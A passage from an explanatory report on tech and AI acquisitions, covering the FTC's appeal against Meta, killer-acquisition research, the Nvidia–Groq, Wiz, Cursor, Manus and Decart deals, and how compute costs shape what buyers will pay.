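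The FTC could have sued under a different law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) explains that Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that harm competition, including completed ones, without requiring proof of a monopoly. The FTC may have preferred the monopoly law because an earlier case against Microsoft set a low standard for proving that a dominant firm's conduct against a young competitor helped preserve its monopoly. Lawyers disagree about whether that standard applies to acquisitions.

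The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026. It argues that the court should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, five years before the ruling (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). Meta replied in August that the FTC's reading of the statute was unprecedented and conflicted with recent Supreme Court rulings (MLex, 2026, *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case*). The appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta on 27 August. In October the FTC was still asking the judges to revive the case (MediaPost, 2026, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*).

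*Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026) supports the FTC and argues that the court committed the "Cellophane fallacy", named after a 1956 case against the chemical company du Pont. A monopolist raises its price until any further increase would drive away too many customers. At that price, customers are ready to switch even to poor substitutes, so measuring switching there makes the monopolist appear to have plenty of competition. In the du Pont case, the Supreme Court counted other flexible wrappings as competitors even though cellophane cost two to seven times as much.

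Meta's apps are free, so the nearest equivalent to a price increase is a drop in quality, such as more ads. The economists cite the experiment in which removing all ads increased people's time on Facebook by only 7%. They take this as a sign that Meta could profitably show a lot of ads because few users would leave over them, which is consistent with monopoly power. Boasberg had concluded that users were not getting a worse deal, because Meta's ads and apps had improved as the number of ads rose.

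The economists' objection matters most for old acquisitions, because a purchase that stopped a rival from growing helped shape the market a decade later. They also warn that a monopolist could delay a case until its market had changed. But the FTC faces a difficult appeal, because much of the ruling rests on findings of fact, which appeals courts usually overturn only for clear error.

### Purchases that end a product

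Researchers can look for defensive motives without reading a buyer's emails by checking what happens to the products it buys. Suppose a drug project needs another $1 billion of development and would then earn $2 billion. An independent owner would finish it and make $1 billion. But if $1.5 billion of those earnings would come from patients who already take the buyer's own drug, the buyer would spend $1 billion to gain only $0.5 billion in new earnings, so it would stop the project.

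In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma tested whether drug companies buy possible rivals to shut down their projects, using data on more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug that treated the same kind of illness by the same mechanism. After a purchase, overlapping projects were about 23% less likely to continue in development than projects that didn't overlap. The difference was larger when the buyer had few competitors or the patent on its own drug had many years left, which is when it had the most profit to protect.

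"Killer Acquisitions" estimated that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were made to end a drug project. These deals were unusually common just below the size at which companies had to notify the American authorities. The estimate comes from comparing groups of projects, so it doesn't identify which individual purchases had this motive. Drug projects are also easier to follow than software because they go through separate stages of testing, while a software company can close an app and use its code elsewhere.

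In *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (2021), Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch followed 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. The buyers had stopped offering about 60% of the acquired products under their original names. Gautier and Lamesch looked for closures that might have removed a competitor from one of the buyer's main markets and found only one possible case, Facebook's purchase of Masquerade, which made selfie filters. They concluded that the five companies were mostly buying technology, features and staff as a substitute for doing their own research.

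*Big Tech Acquisitions* (2021), a smaller study by Pauline Affeldt and Reinhold Kesler, found that about half of the Google Play apps bought by the same five companies had disappeared. The remaining apps often became free but requested more access to personal data.

The technology studies are good evidence against the idea that large companies routinely buy competitors to shut them down. They are much weaker evidence about defensive value in general, because a buyer can remove a competitor and still keep its product. Instagram and WhatsApp would not count as killer acquisitions, since Facebook kept both and invested in them. After buying Instagram, Facebook ended its own product, Facebook Camera. Economists call this a reverse killer acquisition.

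A buyer that keeps both products can still stop them from competing hard. The FTC presented evidence that Meta limited its efforts to grow Instagram so that the app would not take too many users from Facebook. The FTC also argued that Meta could show more ads on one app because annoyed users would often move to the other, where Meta would still earn revenue from them. If Instagram had stayed independent, it would have gained the users who left Facebook, along with the revenue from them.

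### Nvidia and Groq

The largest AI-era dispute about a deal's defensive value concerns Nvidia and Groq, a startup that designs chips only for inference. Nvidia has roughly 90% of the market for the high-end graphics chips that data centres use for AI. On 24 December 2025, the two companies announced that Nvidia would license Groq's technology and hire many of its key staff, including its founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. Groq remains a separate company, and because the licence is non-exclusive, it may license the same designs to others.

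The reported price was $20 billion, almost three times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued Groq three months earlier. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts it at $17 billion. Neither figure separates what Nvidia paid for the licence from what it paid for the staff.

In a March 2026 letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued that Nvidia had in effect bought a competitor while avoiding the usual merger review (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Nvidia faces more competition in inference than in training, and Groq advertised its chips as up to ten times more energy-efficient than graphics chips for running language models. The senators also doubted that a non-exclusive licence would preserve competition, because other companies would be licensing designs whose creators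 now worked for Nvidia.

Their most concrete evidence concerns OpenAI, which was reportedly considering Groq's chips for some inference work because it wanted something more efficient than Nvidia's. The talks ended after the deal, and OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia. Defensive value measures sales like this one, though OpenAI might have chosen Nvidia anyway.

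Nvidia argues that it wanted to use Groq's technology. Huang told employees that the company planned to add Groq's processors to its own systems to serve more kinds of inference and real-time work. Nvidia has since said the arrangement supports innovation, according to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*.

Nvidia's actions fit this explanation. On 16 March 2026, less than three months after the deal, it announced the Groq 3 LPX, an inference system for its Vera Rubin computers that uses Groq's chip technology. Designing a new chip usually takes years, so Nvidia probably relied on work Groq had already done. By October the technology was beginning to contribute to Nvidia's inference business, according to *Nvidia (NVDA)’s $20 Billion Groq Deal Faces a Legal Test*, an article on the investor site Insider Monkey.

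Nvidia could gain both from selling Groq's technology and from preventing Groq's engineers from improving it for someone else. Nvidia clearly did not buy the technology just to shelve it, but that does not rule out a defensive motive, since Facebook also kept Instagram running.

The price doesn't help an outsider much to separate the two, because Nvidia is so large that plausible assumptions could justify it either way. The stock market valued Nvidia at $5 trillion in October 2025. If a successful Groq could have cost it 5% of that, or $250 billion, then preventing an 8% chance of such a loss would be worth $20 billion. But Nvidia could also justify the same price without any defensive value if Groq's technology made its own business 0.4%, or $20 billion, more valuable.

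Internal documents like those in the Meta case would be better evidence, and investigators may now obtain them. Stanciuc reported in September that the Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust review (*The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, 2026). Under federal rules, the authorities must look at the substance of a deal and disregard any arrangement that companies use to avoid notifying them. Even if investigators found that Nvidia chose a licence for that reason, they would still have to establish how much competition Groq would have offered on its own.

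## AI-era deals that still buy products and customers

In 2026 Google and SpaceX paid a combined $92 billion for two startups, the security company Wiz and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Nvidia left Groq as a separate company, but Google and SpaceX bought the startups whole and kept selling their products. Both deals contradict the claim that AI-era buyers want only people. Unlike Instagram and WhatsApp, Wiz and Cursor had large revenue from paying customers, so the buyers could start their valuations from that revenue.

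### Pricing a business with paying customers

Most business software companies sell subscriptions. Their main financial measure is annual recurring revenue, which is what current subscribers would pay over a year if nothing changed. Run rate is similar, but it scales up revenue from the latest month or quarter to a full year. Investors quote a company's price as a multiple of either figure, so one that sells for $2 billion with $100 million of recurring revenue has a multiple of 20.

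The multiple is shorthand for a forecast of growth, which has two parts:

next year's recurring revenue = this year's recurring revenue × net retention + revenue from new customers

Net retention is what last year's customers pay this year as a share of what they paid last year. At 110%, the customers who stay increase their spending by more than the company loses from those who leave.

Suppose the hypothetical transcription startup has $100 million of recurring revenue and net retention of 110%, and that new customers add $60 million, $80 million, $90 million, $100 million and $100 million over the next five years. Its recurring revenue reaches $674 million in the fifth year. Until then it spends everything it earns on growth, so a buyer counts only what the company will be worth at the end. If mature software companies sell for six times revenue, that is about $4 billion. At a discount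 rate of 15%, the startup is worth $2 billion today on its own.

| Case | Recurring revenue in year 5 ($ millions) | Value today ($ billions) | Multiple of current revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 110% net retention | 674 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Independent, 90% net retention | 420 | 1.3 | 13 |
| Owned by the office-software firm, with three times the new sales | 1,701 | 5.1 | 51 |

The $3 billion of synergy comes from the buyer's sales channels. The buyer's salespeople can add transcription to a contract that a customer is about to renew. If that triples sales to new customers, a price that looks absurd for an independent company can still make sense for this buyer, though it would have to subtract the cost of the extra selling from the gain.

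A revenue multiple can also be misleading because it doesn't account for the cost of earning the revenue. Ordinary software costs little to provide to one more customer, but every request to an AI product adds inference costs. If two companies each have $100 million in revenue, and one spends $20 million serving its customers while the other spends $90 million, the first has eight times as much left for everything else. Applying the same multiple to both would overprice the second.

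### Wiz

Wiz sells cloud security software. It turned down Google's first offer, and Fortune's *Wiz founders’ bold bet* (2025) put the gain from refusing at $9 billion. In March 2025, Google agreed to pay $32 billion in cash, and it completed the purchase on 11 March 2026. Competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere had cleared the deal without conditions, according to *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026), a notice from Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that advised Google.

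Wiz reportedly passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue in 2025 (Çıtak, 2026, *Google completes its largest-ever acquisition with $32 billion Wiz deal*), so Google paid up to 32 times revenue. Under the assumptions in the example, Wiz would need nearly $11 billion of recurring revenue within five years to be worth that much, or growth of about 60% a year. A fast-growing company might manage this alone, but the price is much easier to justify if Google's sales force helps.

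In its accounts, Google's parent, Alphabet (2026), describes the purchase of Wiz as an investment in AI-driven security and in multicloud, the use of several cloud providers at once. Google's actions fit that description. Wiz keeps its brand, according to SecurityWeek's *Wiz Joins Google Cloud as Landmark Acquisition Closes* (2026), and CRN's *Google Closes $32B Wiz Acquisition* reported that Wiz will still support customers who use Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Restricting Wiz to Google's cloud would have driven away some of the customers Google had just paid for.

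In its preliminary accounts, Alphabet allocates a purchase price of $29.5 billion for Wiz, excluding pay that depends on later work. It values Wiz's customer relationships at $4.5 billion and its technology at $3.6 billion, making customer relationships the largest identifiable asset. It also records $22.7 billion of goodwill, which it attributes mainly to expected synergies. Goodwill includes the value of Wiz's staff, so talent could be a large part of the price, but Google also bought a business with valuable customers.

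Alphabet's management expected that combining the companies would reduce Google Cloud's profit margin by a low single-digit amount for the rest of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Cursor

Cursor, made by Anysphere, is a code editor in which AI models write and change software. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts Anysphere's annual revenue at $65 million in November 2024, and ABI Research's *SpaceX Acquires Cursor for US$60 Billion* gives a reported $4 billion by June 2026.

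In April 2026 SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI two months earlier, announced an agreement to either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. Daily Sabah reported in *Fresh off IPO, SpaceX to buy AI coding platform Cursor for $60B* that SpaceX told regulators in June it would buy Cursor, paying entirely in shares. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*.

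In *SpaceX x Cursor*, an analysis for the data firm PitchBook, Granda (2026) calculated that the $60 billion price was 30 times Cursor's $2 billion revenue run rate in April. Revenue had reportedly doubled by June, which cut the multiple to 15, so a multiple for a company growing this fast means little without a date.

SpaceX agreed to pay up to $60,000 per daily user for Cursor, which had more than 1 million daily users in April. Facebook had offered about $33 per user for Instagram. The comparison is rough, but different ways of counting users can't explain such a large gap. The gap comes mostly from revenue, since Cursor was already earning up to $2,000 a year per daily user and Instagram was earning nothing.

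Cursor's costs make its revenue less impressive. The journalist 鲍 reported in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a history of the company on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, that its gross margin had been persistently negative, meaning Cursor spent more on serving its customers than they paid. An owner with its own chips and models could reduce that cost, which would be a large synergy. Cursor (2026) gave much the same reason for the sale, saying that SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models and offer them more cheaply.

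SpaceX may also have wanted the engineers. Morningstar's *SpaceX* describes the purchase as a quick way to bring in a team that can make Grok, SpaceX's AI model, better at coding. Granda thinks SpaceX was paying for Cursor's model, data and access to customers. The terms of the April agreement suggest SpaceX wanted more than the engineers, because it could have paid $10 billion for Cursor's help with training a model. By paying $60 billion, it also got the product, the customers and a lasting claim on future data, and kept Cursor away from rivals.

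The $60 billion may overstate what SpaceX gave up, since Morningstar considered SpaceX's shares overvalued. Morningstar judged the deal roughly neutral for shareholders because it expected revenue from business customers to make up for the new shares. It lowered its estimate of SpaceX's value from $63 to $62 a share.

Cursor's effect on SpaceX's revenue so far is probably modest. SpaceX's AI revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). That figure includes revenue from computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google. At June's reported rate, Cursor would have brought in about $0.5 billion, or a tenth of the increase, during the seven weeks of the quarter when SpaceX owned it.

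### Manus

Meta also bought an AI product that already had users, but China made it undo the deal. In December 2025, Meta paid more than $2 billion for Manus, whose AI agent carries out tasks such as market research and data analysis. Meta called it one of the leading agents of its kind, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Meta initially kept the service running, and in February Manus launched agents on Telegram, a competitor of Meta's WhatsApp.

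Manus was headquartered in Singapore but began in China, and Beijing ordered Meta to reverse the purchase on national security grounds. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to stop using Manus. Stan also reported that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. In September Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

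### Smaller purchases of developer tools

In the first week of November 2026, Meta announced that it had bought Conductor, an app that lets programmers run several coding agents at once. The team joined Meta's AI lab, and Conductor immediately stopped accepting new users. It closed its cloud service on 20 November and refunded subscribers. The desktop app will receive new models and important fixes only until early 2027, according to *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* (Dina, 2026). Meta had launched its own coding agent, Muse Code, in August, so it had little reason to keep a second product for the same customers. The deal looks much more like an acqui-hire than a purchase of a product and its customers, although Conductor's chief executive promised users "something new" early in 2027.

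OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre Computer Company, which stores code written by AI agents. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer*, reported that OpenAI plans to build the features of Pierre's paid service into its coding tool, Codex. Codex already used two of Pierre's free software libraries, which OpenAI will keep available to everyone. Pierre's team will also work on new OpenAI products. So OpenAI is buying technology it already uses as well as people, even if it eventually stops offering Pierre's service as a separate product.

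### Why deal counts can mislead

Neither Meta nor OpenAI disclosed a price for these purchases, which is common for small deals. A listed company generally has to publish the price only when the deal is large enough to matter to its investors. Any total of published prices therefore leaves out many purchases of small teams.

In a hypothetical year with 100 AI acquisitions, 90 buy teams for an undisclosed $20 million each, and ten buy products for a published $1 billion each. Talent deals make up 90% of the acquisitions, but products account for all of the published spending and 85% of the actual total of $11.8 billion.

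SecurityWeek counted 426 cybersecurity deals announced in 2025, but that count gives Wiz the same weight as a startup with five employees. Counts of AI deals are even harder to interpret because so many software companies now call themselves AI companies. Some totals also omit licensing deals like Nvidia's with Groq, which include some of the largest payments for talent. Aggregate figures therefore can't show whether buyers have moved from acquiring products to acquiring people. The Wiz and Cursor deals show that some buyers still pay for products, but not how typical such purchases are.

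### How firmly AI products hold their users

A product's price depends heavily on whether customers stay. In the example, reducing net retention from 110% to 90% removed more than a third of the startup's value. AI products are likely to lose customers more easily than social networks do. A chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends don't use it, and customers can pay for two assistants and use whichever is better that month. Programmers can switch particularly easily because their code is usually in ordinary files that any editor can open.

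Cursor's experience supports this. It relied on Anthropic's models, and an employee told reporters that Cursor had once provided 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic then launched a competing tool, Claude Code. By February 2026 Claude Code had a run rate of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's, according to 鲍. Many developers said on social media that they had cancelled Cursor and moved to Claude Code.

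Such posts don't show how many customers left, and Cursor's revenue roughly doubled in the next four months. But a newcomer overtook Cursor despite its large user base, and a strong network effect might have prevented that. Fast growth makes retention hard to judge, because new customers can hide the loss of old ones. SpaceX may not learn how loyal Cursor's customers are until the market for coding tools slows.

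Habit helps AI products keep users, especially in companies, which have to check a new tool's security, negotiate a contract and retrain staff before they switch. By 鲍's account, Cursor serves 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, so its customers may be more loyal than the individual programmers who complain online.

An assistant can also become more useful as it stores a person's files, past conversations and preferences. This makes it harder to leave, but it isn't a network effect, because the benefit comes only from that person's own use. Leaving is easier if users can take their information with them. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reported that when Manus left Meta, it told some users to back up their work before it deleted data created since the purchase. Conductor likewise asked customers to export their work. Copying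 files is fairly easy, but moving everything an assistant has learned about someone's habits would probably be much harder.

Cursor may have a weak network effect because it trained its Composer model on data from its users, so more use can improve the product for everyone. A competitor with a better model or other data could still catch up.

A startup's users can be more or less valuable to a buyer depending on how easily the buyer can already put a product in front of people. Billions of people already use Meta's apps, and its Muse assistant has passed 10 million users, so Conductor's customers could add little to its reach. SpaceX had much less access to professional programmers, and Cursor gave it an established way to sell to them. Cursor's customers were therefore probably worth far more to SpaceX than Conductor's were to Meta.

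## How scarce compute changes what is worth buying

AI companies want more compute than most of them can afford. Startups that cannot pay for the chips they need become more willing to sell, and Cursor cited access to SpaceX's chips as a reason for selling itself. Scarce compute also makes software or people that get more work out of each chip most valuable to the buyers with the most chips.

The largest buyers of chips spend enormous sums. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled four companies' forecasts of their capital spending for the year:

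| Company | Forecast for 2026 ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 |
| Google | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 170 |
| Meta | 135–145 |
| Total | 720–740 |

Most of this money goes to data centres. In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Even they cannot always buy the capacity they want. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering it.

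The spending is also using up their cash. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in it, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to *Amazon's eye-watering spending is overshadowing growth* (Nusca, 2026). Such a company has a strong reason to look for savings.

### What an efficiency gain is worth

A buyer can estimate the value of more efficient software with one multiplication:

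value today = annual compute spending × share saved × discount factor

The discount factor converts a yearly saving into a single sum in today's money. For a saving that lasts n years at a discount rate of r, the factor is (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r. Over five years at 10%, it is about 3.8.

For a hypothetical company that spends $50 billion a year on compute, software that saves 4% of this would be worth $2 billion a year, or about $7.6 billion over five years after discounting. A company that spends $5 billion a year would value the same software at about $0.76 billion. This tenfold gap would hold at any rate of saving, because the software costs about the same to develop however many chips it runs on. The larger company would have to pay close to $7.6 billion only if another very large user of compute also wanted the software.

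The formula overstates the software's value if the buyer's own engineers would have found some of the savings anyway, or if the buyer could get them by licensing the software. It understates the value when chips are hard to get, because a company with customers waiting would use the freed chips to serve them. If each dollar of compute brings in $1.50 of revenue, $2 billion of freed capacity brings in $3 billion a year, and the software is worth $11.4 billion.

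The same arithmetic applies to people who decide how a company uses its chips. Suppose a research leader chooses which experiments to run on $1 billion of compute a year, and saves 5% of it that her replacement would waste. That is worth $50 million a year, or about $190 million over five years, before her pay. At a startup with $20 million of compute, she would save $1 million a year. The large company can therefore offer her far more than the startup, even if she is no better at her job there. If she leaves after two years, her value to the large company drops to about $87 million.

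### Amazon and Decart

On 23 November 2026, Amazon announced that it would buy the main technology of the Israeli startup Decart and hire its three founders, researchers and engineers. Amazon did not give a price, but Bloomberg's sources put it at about $7.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*). In May, investors had valued the whole company at nearly $4 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Decart raises $300M for its AI optimization software, world models*). The deal still needs regulatory approval.

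Amazon is buying the Decart Optimization Stack (DOS), which makes AI models run faster and more cheaply on several kinds of chip. It works partly on kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations across a chip's many cores. One common method combines several kernels into one that needs less hardware (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*). DOS also includes compilers, which translate a model into instructions for a particular chip.

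Amazon wanted the software that Decart had developed to run its AI models cheaply, but left out the models themselves, Lucy and Oasis, which generate video and virtual environments. These models had once been central to Decart's plans. Its chief executive, Dean Leitersdorf, told Fortune (2025) that Decart was there "to build a billion-user consumer app". But its graphics and gaming models had not produced steady revenue, according to *Anthropic 放弃 60 亿美元收购 Decart 交易* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

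DOS would have to save Amazon about $2 billion a year to be worth $7.5 billion over five years at a 10% discount rate. The share of spending it would need to save depends on how much of Amazon's compute it can improve. The last column shows the same calculation at $6 billion, the price Anthropic discussed before Amazon's deal.

| Compute spending that DOS could improve ($ billions a year) | Saving needed at $7.5 billion | Saving needed at $6 billion |
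|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8% | 15.8% |
| 20 | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Amazon's $220 billion of capital spending also pays for things like warehouses and ordinary servers, so the full figure is too large to use here. But if DOS could improve even a quarter of that spending, a saving of less than 4% would cover the price.

Decart claims much larger gains, including a more than hundredfold improvement in cost efficiency. Amazon is unlikely to get anything close to this across its data centres, since its engineers have already tuned its biggest workloads. Nafea Bshara, an executive at Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, gave a more useful figure in May. He said that Decart's Lucy2 model used more than 80% of the theoretical computing power of Amazon's Trainium3 chip, and that most AI workloads waste a significant share of their hardware. But Decart had designed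 Lucy2 to suit the chip, so the figure doesn't show how much DOS would help with another developer's model.

The formula may also leave out some of what Amazon gains. Amazon rents chips to other companies, and a customer whose model runs more efficiently may rent fewer of them. Amazon benefits if lower costs attract more work, or if DOS leads customers to use Trainium instead of Nvidia's chips, which Amazon has to buy. The second benefit is worth much more to Amazon than to a company that doesn't make chips.

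Amazon was already a Decart customer and had worked with the company on Trainium since 2025. In *Why Amazon might pay billions for Decart*, Bishop (2026) noted in October that Decart said it earned "significant revenue" from licensing its DOS software to cloud providers and AI labs, but hadn't disclosed how much. So Amazon could probably have kept using DOS without buying the company. The purchase gives Amazon engineers who can adapt DOS to each new Trainium chip, and it stops a rival from owning software that Amazon uses. DOS also runs on Nvidia's and Google's chips, so Amazon may have wanted Decart's engineers to stop improving its competitors' hardware.

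The other companies that reportedly considered buying Decart also make, rent out or use chips on a very large scale. i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026) reported that Nvidia, already an investor, held the first serious talks, but the founders preferred Anthropic. Anthropic negotiated at about $6 billion and had nearly finished due diligence when it withdrew in early September. Decart then went back to Nvidia, which declined to reopen talks. Simply Wall St's *Amazon.com (AMZN) Is Reportedly Weighing A Bid For Decart AI* (2026) reported that SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius were also interested in August.

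Anthropic's reasons for leaving are not public. 金融界 connects the decision to Anthropic's preparations for a stock market listing, when investors would examine a price 50% above Decart's latest valuation. It also says Anthropic spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and processors. If that spending were $30 billion a year, DOS would have had to cut it by about 5% to justify a $6 billion price, so the price was not obviously too high.

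Oddly, the price rose after one bidder had left and another had refused to return. Amazon's larger spending and its Trainium business could explain why it was willing to pay more, but not why it had to. The payment terms may explain part of the increase. Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026) reported that Amazon is paying in shares, depending on whether Decart meets certain targets over five years, but i24NEWS reported cash and shares in several instalments. If Amazon paid $1.5 billion at the end of each of the five years, the payments would be worth $5.7 billion today at a 10% discount rate, and less if Decart missed its targets. Amazon's offer may therefore have been worth no more than Anthropic's.

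Globes also reported that the founders, who own about 64% of Decart, must stay five years to collect their full $4.8 billion, with most of it paid in the later years. These terms suggest that Amazon expects to need them for a long time.

### How long a gain lasts

AI is getting cheaper so quickly that the advantage from an efficiency gain may not last five years. Meta told investors in October that it expected to make its Muse assistant more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. At that pace, costs fall by 4% about every six and a half days. A startup's software is worth very little if it only gives a buyer improvements that the buyer's own engineers would have made a week later.

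A gain can still be as valuable when costs fall. The formula depends on total spending, which is growing because companies use the savings to run more and larger models. A 4% saving is still 4% if it comes on top of everyone else's improvements. It loses its value when competitors publish the same method, a chip's manufacturer adds it to the standard software, or a new kind of model makes the old kernels useless.

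The example of the company that spends $50 billion on compute shows how much this matters. The first line assumes that the 4% saving lasts five years, and the others assume that it halves every year.

| Case | Value today ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| The saving stays at 4% | 7.6 |
| It halves every year | 3.3 |
| It halves every year, but compute spending grows by 40% a year | 4.5 |
| It halves every year, but the team finds another 4% each year | 11.9 |

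If the saving halves every year, the software loses more than half its value, and even fast growth in spending offsets only part of the loss. A team that keeps finding new savings is worth more than three times as much as the software alone. Rapid progress is therefore a good reason not to pay billions for a fixed piece of code, but it is also a reason to hire the people who wrote it and pay them to stay. The terms Globes reported would make sense for a buyer who thought this way.

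The last line is optimistic. The easiest savings usually come first, and a team may find fewer after it joins a large company. If Decart's engineers found nothing new after the first year, Amazon would have to recover what it paid from software that was quickly becoming outdated.

### Startups that cannot afford to stay independent

Compute also affects the lowest price a seller will accept. Imagine a startup planning an AI model that would cost $1 billion to train and has an even chance of being worth $3 billion, and otherwise nothing. On average, the plan would gain $500 million. But if the startup can raise only $400 million, it can't train the model, and its owners might expect just $300 million from a smaller product. A large company that can pay for the training could offer them $400 million, and both sides would be better off.

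In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the AI models then in use had cost about $100 million each to train and that some of those in training would cost closer to $1 billion. Two startups that gave up training their own large models that year had raised much less than they would have needed to keep up:

- Adept, which was developing AI agents for office work, had raised about $415 million. When its founders left for Amazon in June 2024, the company explained that continuing with its original plan would have meant devoting a lot of attention to raising money for its models.
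- Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, had raised about $190 million before its founders went to Google in August 2024. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, later told the Financial Times that training the most advanced models had become too expensive even for a startup with a very large budget.

Adept's total funding would have paid for about four training runs at $100 million each, but less than half of one at $1 billion. Character.AI's would have paid for less than a fifth of a $1 billion run. Both companies also had to pay for staff, failed experiments and inference.

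Adept and Character.AI gave these explanations just after losing their founders, and the cost of chips is a less embarrassing reason for that than a shortage of customers. Investors might also have given Adept more money if its product had been selling well. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion before its founders went to Microsoft in March 2024, so a lack of money for training can't explain every such departure. Still, the sums are consistent with what Adept and Character.AI said.

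A startup can also avoid the cost by no longer training large models. Character.AI kept its chatbot service and began relying more on models made by others. This works for companies whose main strength is their product, but it is little use to researchers who want to build the best model.

Decart is a less clear case. Leitersdorf said joining Amazon would give his team "the scale, the customers, and the infrastructure" to move faster than it could alone, but Decart had raised $300 million only six months earlier. Cursor wanted SpaceX's chips even though it had billions of dollars in revenue. Both could have survived on their own, but each expected to achieve more with a larger company's compute.

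### Buying the data centres

Some buyers want computing capacity. In July 2025, CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, agreed to buy its landlord, Core Scientific, for about $9 billion in shares. Core Scientific had started as a bitcoin miner and now leased out data centres where CoreWeave kept many of its chips. The purchase would have given CoreWeave ownership of its landlord's data centres, with about 1.3 gigawatts of power.

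CoreWeave expected the deal to eliminate more than $10 billion of lease payments over 12 years. Spread evenly and discounted at 10%, those payments are worth about $5.7 billion today, and as owner CoreWeave would have had to pay the costs of running the sites. Other benefits therefore had to justify the rest of the price, such as cheaper borrowing and room to expand on sites that already had access to electricity.

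Core Scientific's shareholders rejected CoreWeave's offer on 30 October 2025. The offer was for a fixed number of CoreWeave shares, whose price had fallen since July, so it was by then worth less than Core Scientific's own market price. Two Seas Capital, a large shareholder, had argued that the offer was too low from the start. AI companies were competing for sites with power, so the owners of those sites could expect to do well by staying independent.

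CoreWeave kept its leases, so it could still use the data centres, but it lost the chance to control them and to decide who would use any new space after the existing leases ended. After a failed acqui-hire, by contrast, the buyer may get nothing.

### Renting, or taking compute as investment

Owning chips is usually cheaper than renting them for a company that will need the capacity for a long time. Suppose a cluster costs $1 billion, lasts five years and costs $100 million a year to run, while renting a similar one costs $400 million a year. At a 10% discount rate, owning the cluster for five years costs $1.38 billion in today's money, and renting costs $1.52 billion. But if the company needs the chips for only two years and can then sell them for $400 million, owning costs $0.84 billion and renting costs $0.69 billion. Renting also protects the company if a better chip arrives and the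 old ones lose their value sooner than expected.

Large companies combine owning data centres with leasing them. Meta has taken a 20% share in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It will contribute about $8 billion, then lease the finished buildings, starting in 2028 and 2029. At the end of September 2026, Google had $152 billion of obligations for leases that had not yet begun and similar commitments, according to Fitzgerald. It had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. A company that can sign contracts on this scale seldom needs to buy another company just to get its chips.

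A startup without the cash to rent chips can pay for them with its own shares. In 2023, the news site Semafor reported that a significant part of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI came as cloud computing instead of cash. Such a deal can be cheap for the investor. If a cloud company spends $600 million to provide chip time that normally sells for $1 billion, and the chips would otherwise have been idle, it gets $1 billion of shares for $600 million. The startup gets its compute without being acquired, but its owners give up part of the company and it may come to depend on one supplier's chips.

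This arrangement can replace an acquisition when the startup mainly lacks compute and the investor is content with a share of the profits and a large customer. It gives the investor much less control over what the startup's engineers work on. Amazon already had a commercial partnership with Decart, whose engineers were improving Trainium but were also free to improve Nvidia's and Google's chips.

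## What a team of researchers or engineers is worth

A company that wants a startup's engineers to work only for it has to decide what the team is worth.

### Buying teams before the AI boom

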